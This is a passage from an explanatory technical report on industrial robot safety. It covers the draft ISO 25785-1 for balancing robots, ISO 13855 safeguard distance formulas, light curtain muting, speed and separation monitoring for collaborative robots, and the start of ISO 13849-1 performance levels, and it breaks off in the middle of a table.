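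Employers can also keep people far enough away that a falling robot cannot reach them, although this gives up much of the benefit of a robot designed to work in spaces built for people. Researchers are also trying to make failures less harmful. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found growing interest in flexible mechanisms and in control systems that can cope with hardware failures and falls. These could make a fall less likely or less severe, but they do not give the robot a safe state without power.

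#### The draft standard, ISO 25785-1

ISO is preparing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It will cover robots with two or four legs and those that balance on wheels. Part 2 will cover their integration into complete applications.

The standard was still some way from publication in 2026. ISO had a working draft in June 2025 and had sent a committee draft to its members for consultation by June 2026. The standard appears to have still been at that stage in late 2026. The draft's public summary does not specify which way of stopping a balancing robot the standard will accept.

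Carole Franklin of the American automation association A3 said in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She expected publication around May 2028, 36 months after the project's approval, and called that fast for a standard. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, also gives a three-year timeline but counts from July 2025.

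The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover robots in homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that someone steers remotely could therefore be excluded, even though it would fall over in the same way. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reported in September on another new international standard, which tests how well legged service robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles but does not set safety requirements.

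European adoption has also begun. The German standards body DIN lists 9 January 2026 as the start of the European project in its entry *prEN ISO 25785-1*. If publication slips to May 2028 or later, manufacturers will have to apply the Machinery Regulation to balancing robots for at least 16 months without this standard. Even after publication, they will have no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the European version.

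In the meantime, manufacturers have to work directly from Annex III, which fits walking robots awkwardly. Section 1.3.1 requires machinery to be stable enough not to fall over, and to have a means of anchorage if its shape does not make it stable enough. Anchoring a walking robot would defeat its purpose. A manufacturer could argue that the state of the art does not allow full compliance, but would have to show that no safer way of stopping the robot was available.

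## Stops triggered by guards, light curtains and scanners

When a person opens a gate or walks into a scanner's field, a sensor signals a safety controller, the controller sends a stop command to the drive, and the drive or a brake stops the machine. Each step takes time while the person keeps moving, so designers must place the sensor far enough from the danger for the machine to stop before the person reaches it.

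### From detection to standstill

A guard switch reacts when a gate leaves its closed position, so it detects the gate's movement, not a person's presence. A light curtain sends parallel beams from one post to another and reacts when something blocks a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat area, often just above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits.

Guards, light curtains and scanners usually trigger a stop by switching a signal off. A light curtain keeps its outputs on while its beams are clear, and the controller stops the machine when the outputs go off. A cut cable or a dead power supply also removes the signal, so either fault stops the machine just as a hand in the beam would.

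This arrangement helps manufacturers meet two rules in Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Under section 1.4.2.2, on interlocking guards, and section 1.4.3, on protective devices, a missing or failed component must stop the machine or prevent it from starting. Protective devices must also remain fully effective or give a stop command if the power supply or a network connection fails. But some faults leave the signal on, for example when a damaged cable connects the output wire to a live one, so designers also use duplicate circuits and automatic checks.

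The sensor is usually the fastest part of the chain, and a heavy arm takes much longer to brake than the electronics take to react. Keyence's *Light Curtain Installation and Safety Distance (Minimum Distance)* gives a response time of 0.0069 seconds for one of its light curtains. A person walking at 1.6 m/s moves about a centimetre in that time. In *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, Slovák, Melicher and colleagues (2021) add up the response times of the scanner, the robot's controller, the safety logic and the robot itself.

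### When a gate has to stay locked

An interlocked gate triggers a stop when it opens and must also prevent a start until it is closed. Interlocking is enough if the machine stops before anyone can walk from the gate to the moving parts. If an operator could reach those parts before they stop, section 1.4.2.2 also requires guard locking, which keeps the gate closed and locked until the risk of injury has ended.

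The carriage in the earlier example took 4.1 seconds to coast to a halt after a power cut. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 6.6 metres. If the gate were closer than that to the carriage's path, the integrator would have to lock it. With controlled braking, the carriage stopped in 0.6 seconds, so a gate about a metre away would not need a lock, provided the braking worked.

With guard locking, the worker asks for access and the machine stops before the gate opens, rather than stopping because the gate has opened. A designer can set the lock to release after a fixed delay or when a sensor detects that the machine has stopped. A fixed delay is simpler, but the gate could open while a drum is still spinning if the brake has failed.

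A lock can also trap someone inside a machine. Section 1.5.14 of Annex III requires machines to have a way to prevent people from being enclosed or, if that is impossible, a way to summon help.

### The distance formula

Section 1.4.1 requires guards and protective devices to be at "an adequate distance from the danger zone". ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate that distance. An annex to its European edition links the standard's clauses to sections 1.4.1, 1.4.2.2 and 1.4.3 of the old Machinery Directive, which have the same numbers in the new Regulation.

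Suppose a person passes the sensor at speed *K*, and the machine takes time *T* to stop after the sensor detects them. The person covers *K* × *T* in that time, so the sensor must be at least that far from the danger. The sensor may also react late, because a hand can slip between two beams before a thicker part of the arm blocks one. The designer therefore adds an allowance, *C*, for how far a body part can get before detection:

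*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

This is the formula in ISO's first edition, from 2002. *T* is the sensor's maximum response time plus the time the machine needs to stop after receiving the signal.

The 2024 edition keeps the same reasoning but divides the allowance in two, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*

- *S* is the separation distance, which earlier editions called the minimum distance. It may not be less than 100 mm.
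- *K* is the approach speed of the body or a body part.
- *T* is the overall system response time. A manufacturer can measure it, taking the highest of ten results, or calculate it from the response times of the control system and the machine plus a tolerance.
- *D*DS is the reaching distance, which replaces *C*. It allows for reaching over, through or under the sensor's field before the sensor reacts.
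- *Z* covers factors that depend on the application, such as measurement errors, reflections and weakening brakes.

The 2024 edition also changes where *T* ends. In the 2002 edition, it ended when the hazardous motion ceased or the machine reached a safe condition. It now ends when the machine achieves "the intended risk reduction", which ISO notes can happen while parts are still moving. An arm that has slowed enough to be harmless might qualify.

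Other additions cover interlocking guards and controls operated with one hand or foot. Designers must also account for a danger that moves towards the person after detection. For mobile machines, the edition adds distances that change with the machine's movement, an approach also used for collaborative robots.

### The person as a moving body

If a robot arm stops 0.4 seconds after a scanner detects someone, the approach speed is 1.6 m/s and the allowances are zero, then:

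*S* = 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m

Now suppose the cell has no scanner, and a colleague has to notice the person and press a button. If this takes one second, which is within the range of the reaction times from the 1980s experiments, *T* rises to 1.4 seconds:

*S* = 1.6 × (1.0 + 0.4) = 2.24 m

The colleague's reaction accounts for 1.6 metres of that distance. Even 2.24 metres is enough only if the colleague always reacts within a second. *T* has to cover the worst case, and *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* applies this to every component that contributes to the safety function. Engineers can find a worst case for a scanner but not for a colleague who might be looking the other way, so no distance would make that arrangement safe.

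The formula treats the person as a body approaching at speed *K*, not as someone who controls the machine. The distance does not depend on whether they have seen the robot, read the warning sign or mean to stop. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* (Walter, Bexten and colleagues, 2022) points out that the related formula for collaborative robots leaves out evasive movements. A person who notices the arm and steps back therefore has a larger margin than the designer calculated, but someone who keeps walking while looking at a phone still has the calculated margin.

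The same reasoning applies when a person operates the machine. Some presses start only when the operator pushes two buttons at once, one with each hand. The designer uses the speed of a hand to work out how far the buttons must be from the press, so that a hand leaving them cannot reach the tool while it is dangerous.

### Where 1.6 and 2 metres per second come from

ISO 13855 assumes that hands and arms move at 2 m/s and that people walk at 1.6 m/s. Someone close to a machine can reach into it, but someone further away has to walk to it first. According to Pilz, designers first calculate the safety distance at 2 m/s. If it is above 500 mm, they may recalculate it at 1.6 m/s, but the result must be at least 500 mm. The robot arm that takes 0.4 seconds to stop would need 800 mm at 2 m/s, so the designer may use the 640 mm calculated at 1.6 m/s. If the arm took 0.28 seconds, the distance would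 be 560 mm at 2 m/s and 448 mm at 1.6 m/s, so the designer would have to use at least 500 mm.

The first edition of ISO 13855, which was based on a 1998 European standard, took its distances from data on population groups likely to be found in European countries. It included an annex on walking speeds and stride lengths. The current edition describes the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience".

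American rules for presses also use 1.6 m/s, but as a hand speed. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues) traces it to an experiment that Löbl published in 1935. Five men made a total of 79 movements from a press lever to a target plate. The fastest movement reached 1.58 m/s. Löbl rounded this up and thought it was the maximum speed of a human hand. OSHA adopted the figure for two-hand controls in 1974. *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017) reports that American standards for robots and automated systems later adopted it too.

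Later experiments measured faster hand speeds. In 1987 Pizatella and Moll tested 60 industrial workers, and some of the younger ones exceeded 2 m/s. Garnett and colleagues then used motion capture to test 60 students aged 19 to 30 as they reached from buttons towards a simulated press. The 95th percentile speed was 1.51 m/s from waist-high buttons, just below the American figure, and 2.825 m/s from shoulder-high buttons. For reaches from shoulder height, the American figure would have protected fewer than one in ten of the students.

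That result is also well above ISO's 2 m/s for arms and hands. If a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 2 m/s covers 60 cm in that time, and one moving at 2.825 m/s covers about 85 cm. The experiment probably exaggerates the risk at a light curtain, because the students practised, waited for a signal and then reached down as fast as they could. Walter and colleagues note that an arm can briefly exceed 2 m/s but can reach no further than its own length unless the torso follows. Still, the evidence suggests that a single hand speed does not suit every workstation, and that the hand's starting position makes a large difference.

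### How far someone can reach before detection

The reaching distance can matter more than the stopping time. DGUV's *3D-Schutzraum* (2026), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of a robot with a sensor above it that monitors a cylindrical space. The approach speed is 1.6 m/s and the response time 0.3 seconds, so *K* × *T* is 480 mm. The sensor's position error adds 50 mm. The guide then compares sensors that can reliably detect objects of different sizes, and adds the object size itself to the distance:

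| Smallest object the sensor reliably detects | Reaching distance | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

A sensor that detects objects of 55 mm can typically detect an arm from the elbow up, so only the forearm and hand can pass undetected. A sensor that detects objects of 70 mm might miss the whole outstretched arm. Using the finer sensor shortens the required safety distance by 477 mm, about as much as if the robot could stop instantly.

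Scanners near the floor have a similar problem because they detect legs, and a person can lean forward and reach over the field. Slovák and colleagues use the older allowance, *C* = 1,200 − 0.4 × *H*, where *H* is the scanner's height in millimetres. At a height of 300 mm this gives 1,080 mm, which would increase the distance for the robot arm in the earlier example from 0.64 to 1.72 metres. Mounting the scanner higher reduces the allowance, but DGUV warns that someone might get under the field undetected if it is more than 200 mm above the floor.

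If the building is too small for the calculated distance, ISO requires the designer to change the machine or the safeguard. The designer could slow the robot, fit stronger brakes, choose a finer sensor or replace the light curtain with a locked gate.

Large fields also get in people's way. DGUV and its research institute had test subjects work beside a simulated robot and turntable in virtual reality. Cautious people kept extra distance from the protected space, while others took shorter routes and accepted some stops as long as they did not lose too much output. Floor markings alone did not always help people judge where the space began, but adding a warning zone helped. The guide recommends fitting the field closely to the danger zone, partly so that people are less tempted to bypass it.

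### Restarting after a protective stop

After a person walks through a vertical light curtain, its beams are clear again even though the person is now standing beside the robot. If clear beams were enough to restart the robot, it could hit someone the curtain had correctly detected a few seconds earlier.

Restarting a machine after one of these stops normally takes a deliberate action at a control, as it does after an emergency stop. But section 1.2.3 of Annex III allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Section 1.4.3 also requires that moving parts be unable to start while the operator can reach them.

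Whether a machine can safely restart on its own once the sensor is clear depends on whether someone can stand undetected between the sensor and the danger. If a light curtain covers an opening that admits only a hand, the machine may be able to continue safely once the hand is out. ISO 13855 even has rules for light curtains that start the next cycle. A scanner that covers the whole floor around a robot can keep the arm still for as long as someone is there. If a person can get completely inside, where nothing detects them, the designer must take further measures against an unexpected restart.

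One such measure is a reset button outside the cell. ISO requires the designer to check whether someone inside could reach it over, under, around or through the safeguard. If they could, a worker might reset the light curtain while still standing next to the arm. The person at the button must also know that the cell is empty. Under section 1.2.2 of Annex III, the operator must be able to check this from each control position, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is in the danger zone. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts, and people must have time to leave or prevent the start.

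Restarting therefore often depends on a human decision, and a mistaken restart can injure someone, whereas a needless stop only costs some production.

### Muting

A light curtain at the exit of the box-stacking cell would stop the robot each time a full pallet left on the conveyor. Muting avoids this by automatically suspending the light curtain while the pallet passes. Additional sensors usually detect the pallet first, and the controller checks that their signals arrive in the expected order.

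A person might enter along with the pallet or set off the muting sensors when there is no pallet. To reduce these risks, the designer can narrow the opening so that the pallet fills it, limit how long muting lasts, and arrange the sensors so that a walking person is unlikely to trigger them in the sequence that starts muting.

Annex III has no separate rule on muting, the temporary suspension of a light curtain. The closest is section 1.2.5, the rule behind enabling switches, but muting differs because nobody holds a control while a pallet leaves on the conveyor. The manufacturer still has to meet section 1.4.3, so people must be unable to reach moving parts while the light curtain is muted.

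Slovák and colleagues tested a more selective exemption. In their experimental cell, supply trolleys carried radio tags, and a depth camera monitored the area around the robot. An exempted trolley could pass through the safety zones without slowing the robot, but the system did not exempt anything it recognised as a person. This could prevent many unnecessary stops, but it makes safety depend on the system recognising people correctly. An ordinary light curtain stops the machine whether a person, a trolley or a falling box crosses it. With selective exemptions, a person crouching behind a trolley could be in danger if the software treated them as part of the trolley.

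### What the formula leaves out

ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover the 0.64 metres in the earlier example in 0.16 seconds, but the arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop. The standard also applies only to protecting people aged 14 and over. The 2002 edition used adult speeds for children because there were no data specific to children, which shows that the formula is closely tied to industrial workplaces.

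The formula also does not cover hazards that leave the machine, and the standard excludes ejected materials, radiation, heat and fumes. A light curtain that stops a lathe when a hand approaches cannot catch a workpiece that flies out of the chuck. Section 1.4.1 of Annex III requires guards, where possible, to also protect against ejected or falling materials. This is one reason to choose a solid guard even where a light curtain would give easier access.

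Walter and colleagues point out that a person can still walk into a robot that has stopped. The impact then depends on the person's own speed, although a sharp or hot tool could injure them.

The stopping time can also change after installation. A robot's braking distance depends on its load, speed and position, so a heavier gripper can make the original calculation wrong. The first edition of ISO 13855 noted that temperature, slow valves and ageing parts also affect the stopping time. If worn brakes lengthen *T* from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, a person who walks through the sensor's field at 1.6 m/s reaches the arm 0.2 seconds before it stops.

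Designers can allow for some wear. For mechanical power presses, OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* adds time for a brake monitor, a device that checks how long the press takes to stop. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes in *Z* an allowance for weakening brakes on moving machines, such as vehicles. Neither allowance covers a brake that fails completely. ISO 13855 excludes the failure of mechanical parts, so the designer must address that risk separately, for example by fitting a second brake.

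## Speed and separation monitoring in collaborative robots

A fixed scanner field has to be large enough for the robot's fastest movement. It stays that size even when the arm is moving slowly or reaching away from the person, so the robot sometimes stops when it could safely have kept working. Speed and separation monitoring avoids some of these stops. The control system continuously measures the gap between person and robot, calculates the gap needed at that moment, and slows or stops the robot if the measured gap is too small.

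Engineers often call robots that work beside people without a fence "collaborative robots" or "cobots". According to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, the ISO working group on robot safety avoids the word "cobot" because it regards the application, not the robot, as collaborative. Any robot can work in a collaborative application with the right external equipment, but even a small arm may be too dangerous if it is holding a knife. Slovák and colleagues report that collaborative robots can cost from one and a half times to more than twice as much as ordinary ones, so a factory may save money by adding sensors to an ordinary robot.

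### From ISO/TS 15066 to ISO 10218-2

The first detailed rules for collaborative work came in 2016 with ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, better known as ISO/TS 15066. It is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full standard, and it describes four modes:

- Safety-rated monitored stop: the robot stops when a person enters the shared space.
- Hand guiding: a person moves the arm by hand, for example to position a heavy part.
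- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows or stops to keep its distance.
- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch a person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025. IBF Solutions lists only three types of collaboration in the new standard: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The monitored stop remains as the safety function "monitored-standstill", which integrators can use in many kinds of cell.

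The main change for speed and separation monitoring is that the distance formula is now in Annex L, which is normative, so an integrator who claims to follow the standard has to apply it. The integrator must also tell the user the stopping distances and the number of people the system allows for. The specification may not disappear, since ISO (2025) still describes it as a complement to the new standard, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that it will become a standard of its own.

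Unlike the other protective measures, power and force limiting allows contact. The standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps the body part against something. An informative annex gives limits for 29 regions of the body, and integrators must measure the forces and pressures their robot produces. They can reduce these by rounding edges, enlarging the contact surface or covering it with soft material. Contact with the head or face needs its own risk assessment.

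These limits restrict how fast the robot can move, so Hartmann and colleagues expect speed and separation monitoring, or an ordinary fence, to remain the better choice for many faster applications. Power and force limiting is needed when hand and robot have to meet, for example when a worker holds a part while the robot screws it together, but a worker who only brings new parts every few minutes can keep a distance.

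### The separation formula

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before contact. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

*S*p = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

- *S*p is the protective separation distance.
- *S*h is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the robot stops.
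- *S*r is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, before it starts to brake.
- *S*s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- *C* is the intrusion distance from ISO 13855, the allowance for reaching in before the sensor reacts.
- *Z*d is the uncertainty in the person's position, which comes from the sensor's measurement error.
- *Z*r is the uncertainty in the robot's position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives a typical value of 0.1 mm, which is small enough to ignore.

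The formula extends the one for fixed safeguards by adding the robot's own movement. In the full version, the first three terms are integrals of speed over time. They become simpler if the person walks at a constant speed *v*h and the robot moves at *v*r until it brakes with constant deceleration. With a reaction time *T*r and a stopping time *T*s:

*S*h = *v*h × (*T*r + *T*s)

*S*r = *v*r × *T*r

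*S*s = *v*r × *T*s / 2

The person's term includes the stopping time because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. The last term has a factor of one half because a robot that brakes evenly to a halt averages half its initial speed.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in 0.4 seconds, and *C*, *Z*d and *Z*r add up to 0.3 metres:

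*S*p = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.4 / 2 + 0.3

*S*p = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 m

More than half of this distance comes from the person's walking. At 0.25 m/s, the same deceleration stops the robot in 0.1 seconds, and the distance falls to about 0.66 metres. The robot's shorter travel accounts for only 26 cm of the reduction, and the other 48 cm comes from the person having less time to walk before the robot stops.

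| Robot speed | Stopping time | Protective separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.66 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.88 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.4 s | 1.40 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.8 s | 2.74 m |

ISO/TS 15066 lets designers use either fixed worst-case speeds or speeds the system measures as it runs. If the person in the example is standing still, the measured speed is zero, and the required separation distance at a robot speed of 1.0 m/s falls from 1.4 to 0.6 metres. But that person can start walking just after the measurement.

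The speed assumed for the person can greatly change the required separation distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a speed of no more than 0.8 m/s in its experiments because the workspace was small. The robot moved at 0.3 m/s, reacted in 0.08 seconds and stopped in 0.15 seconds, and the allowances came to 12 cm. With constant deceleration, these values give a distance of about 35 cm. If the person were assumed to move at the usual 1.6 m/s, the distance would be about 53 cm.

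### One control cycle

The control system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure where the person is, and the robot's controller reports where the arm is and how fast it is moving.
2. The system calculates *S*p from the current speeds, or from worst-case values.
3. It compares *S*p with the actual gap. If it tracks several parts of the robot and the body, it does this for each pair.
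4. If the gap is large enough, the robot carries on. If not, the system slows or stops it.

With the values from the example, a robot travelling at 1.0 m/s keeps moving while the person is 1.5 metres away. If the next measurement is 1.4 metres, the robot must brake at once. The formula already allows for how much closer the person will get before the robot stops.

A system that can vary the robot's speed can also turn the formula round and calculate the highest speed that the current gap permits. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give this version, in which *d* is the gap, *a* is the robot's deceleration and *C* stands for all the allowances:

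*v*max = √(*v*h² + (*a* × *T*r)² + 2*a* × (*d* − *C*)) − *a* × *T*r − *v*h

With a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and the other values unchanged, a gap of 1.4 metres permits a speed of 1.0 m/s, as before, and a gap of 1 metre permits about 0.62 m/s. Below 0.46 metres, the robot may not move towards the person.

### Slowing down before stopping

Suppose a colleague walks past and comes no closer than 1 metre. A robot that can only run at 1.0 m/s or stop has to stop. A robot that slows to 0.25 m/s in time needs only 0.66 metres of separation, so it can keep working and does not need a restart afterwards.

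The system has to send the slow command before the gap reaches 1.4 metres. Person and robot together close the gap by 26 cm during the 0.1-second reaction time, so the command has to come at about 1.66 metres. If the person then turns away, the robot can speed up again. If they keep approaching, it stops as soon as the gap is too small for its reduced speed.

Slowing down instead of stopping has a larger benefit when someone stays nearby. If a worker stands 1 metre away for ten minutes, a robot that can only run at full speed or stop does nothing in that time, while one that can slow to 0.62 m/s does about six minutes' worth of its normal movement. Slovák and colleagues, however, see the main advantage in places where people often just pass by.

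The rule for slowing a robot can be simple. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while the warning field is clear. When a person enters that field, the robot's speed falls linearly as they approach, reaching zero at the edge of the protective field. More elaborate rules exist, but a safety assessor can easily understand and test this one.

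### Delays in a test cell

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a test cell while ISO was still drafting the specification. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes the cell's two laser scanners, placed about 5 metres apart and 40 cm above the floor. Software grouped the scanners' readings into legs and the legs into people. It drew a circle around each person and four around parts of the robot, and used their positions and speeds to determine when the robot had to stop.

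The team could not time the robot controller's reaction directly, so it compared where the robot stopped under two triggers. It first used a light beam that responded in 0.3 milliseconds, to isolate the robot's own delay, and then the scanners. Detection took 0.251 seconds and the robot's reaction another 0.113 seconds. For the later tests, the team used a total reaction time of 0.41 seconds, in which a person moving at 2 m/s covers 82 cm. The team had not tried to speed up the data links and said such delays would be unacceptable in a real application.

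To avoid endangering a person, the team pushed a mannequin on wheels towards the robot. With a robot speed of 0.5 m/s and an assumed human speed of 2 m/s, the system issued a stop when the gap fell below 2.15 metres, and the robot stopped in time in every approach. When the system used measured speeds instead, the robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, but at 2.0 m/s it was still moving when the mannequin reached the contact threshold. This threshold was a distance of 1.15 metres between the robot's gripper and the centre of the mannequin, so the two did not necessarily touch.

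Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position could explain the overshoot. An arithmetic error may also have contributed. Their formula adds 0.9 metres for the space around the person and 0.25 metres for the space around the robot, but their calculation of 2.15 metres omits the 0.25. Including it would have raised the threshold to 2.40 metres.

The tests also revealed problems that a correct formula does not solve. One person can hide another from the scanners. The software ignored places where it had recorded fixed objects, so if someone moved a table, a person could enter the space it had occupied without being detected. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), by two members of the team, later analysed and tested the formula in the specification and gave guidance on its input values.

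The draft specification at the time provided only for stopping, but the team also tried slowing the robot when someone came near. Slowing reduced the distance needed and showed the person that the system had detected them. A worker who is used to seeing the arm slow down on every approach may also notice when it doesn't.

### A shorter distance for vehicles

Driverless vehicles that deliver parts can make a robot slow down just as people do. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose multiplying the term for the person's movement, *S*h, by a factor that is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. They estimate that at a robot speed of 2.5 m/s, this would cut the required distance from 3.5 to 1.5 metres, so a vehicle could pass closer without slowing the robot.

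They tested whether thermal cameras could tell the difference, treating anything warmer than 24 °C as a person. A camera with a narrow field of view could pick out a person up to 4 metres away, but one with a wide field of view could not reliably distinguish a person from an empty room beyond 2 metres. Both cameras took seven pictures a second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move about 23 cm between pictures.

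The system mistakes a vehicle with a hot motor for a person and slows the robot unnecessarily. But if the camera misses a person, the formula drops the largest part of their safety distance. Slovák and colleagues' exemption for tagged trolleys carries a similar risk.

Himmelsbach and colleagues calculated the gain in efficiency rather than measuring it in production. They also left the intrusion distance and position errors out of their distances. They assume that the arm stops within about 7 cm, but the distances they publish for different walking speeds imply a stopping time of about half a second. In that time, an arm braking evenly from 2.5 m/s would travel about 62 cm. The idea could still save space, but exactly how much is uncertain.

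### Are the worst-case assumptions too cautious?

With worst-case values, even a person standing still counts as walking straight at the robot. Integrators often complain about this. In a 2025 survey of German integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said that safety standards limited the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

The distances can be too large for a real cell. With the NIST team's values and both allowances, a robot moving at 2.0 m/s would need about 4 metres of separation, in a cell whose scanners stood only 5 metres apart. The formula also gives only minimum distances, and Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* that integrators have to increase them to suit the sensors and risks of the application.

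Frequent slowdowns also make output hard to predict. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of random variation in cycle times. This variation matters if the next machine on the line is waiting for the part.

#### Predicting the person's movement

Parma and colleagues reported the most striking figures supporting the objection. They used recorded human movements to simulate a Universal Robots arm picking and placing parts near a person for 15,000 seconds. With a standard speed and separation monitor, set for a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and an allowance of 25 cm, the arm averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that used the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm, it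 averaged 81% and completed 789 laps.

The size of the difference depends on how often the person came near the robot, so it does not show what a typical factory would gain. The predictive controller could also steer the arm slightly off its path, while the standard monitor could only slow the arm down. A version without tight limits on these detours completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of its target points, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace.

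In a test with a real arm and a live person, the gap that the predictive controller calculated sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened when the person's movement changed too quickly for the arm to reverse. Parma and colleagues suggest fixing this with a larger allowance, but that would reduce the efficiency gain. The worst-case assumption is inefficient because it doesn't depend on predicting what the person will do next.

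#### Changing the zone or the work

The employer can also keep the worst-case formula and change the cell instead. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people stood and walked over several shifts in two working factory cells. They found that operators spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture, the device that holds the workpiece. Much of the remaining safety zone was rarely occupied.

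A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by enter it more often. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. Software replayed the recorded movements against several possible fields and looked for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = *c*s × *λ* + *c*p × (1 − *v*/*v*nom)

Here *λ* is how often the field would have stopped the robot, *v* is the speed it permits and *v*nom is the robot's normal speed. *c*s and *c*p are the production time lost to a stop and to running slowly, respectively.

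The method's recommended protective distance for one cell was 1.435 metres, down from 1.744. With the values from the worked example, a cut of that size would lower the permitted robot speed from about 1.29 to 1.03 m/s. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but this is a small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept Bajrami and colleagues from publishing the full data.

Faroni and colleagues change the order of the robot's tasks instead. A neural network trained on past runs predicts how much the safety system will slow the robot on each available task, given where the person is working. If the person is packing boxes on the left, the robot can pick a box that goes to the right. Cycle times fell significantly in their experiments.

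In both methods, the safety system controls when the robot stops. If the camera's estimate of where people usually stand or the network's predicted slowdown is wrong, the factory loses time but the robot still stops. An error in the thermal camera or the predictive controller, however, can bring a moving robot too close to someone. This difference probably matters more to a safety assessor than the number of laps.

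#### The cost on a production line

A well-designed cell may lose much less time than Parma and colleagues' simulation suggests. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that ran without a fence on a line that makes electric motors. A 3D laser scanner monitored the surroundings. The robot slowed to a speed below conservative limits for power and force limiting when something entered an outer zone, and stopped when something entered an inner one.

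The robot inserted and soldered the cables of 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes. At its normal cycle time of 159 seconds, which excludes safety slowdowns and pauses, it would have needed about 4 hours and 46 minutes. The slowdowns and pauses probably account for most of the extra 24 minutes, or about 8%.

The work suited this arrangement because the operator came to load or remove material only every 12 to 15 minutes. A robot that shares a bench with someone all day would lose more time. The trial lasted less than one shift, which is long enough to measure lost time but too short to provide much evidence about rare failures of the safety system.

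#### Why companies leave their zones alone

Bajrami and colleagues could find only two companies to act as test customers. Companies worried about data protection, and the two that took part were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In the German survey, 66% of integrators said that safety data would help them assess risks, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend using such data to choose the zones at the planning stage, before the cell is approved.

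## How reliable an automatic stop must be

The distance formulas assume that the stop works. If a scanner detects someone walking towards a robot but a switch in the motor's power supply has jammed, the arm keeps moving. ISO 13849-1 therefore grades each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. A stop has failed dangerously if it would not work when someone needed it. A fault that needlessly halts the robot interrupts production but does not count as dangerous.

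### Performance levels

The grades, or performance levels (PL), run from a to e. The failure rates in this table come from IDEC, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
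| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
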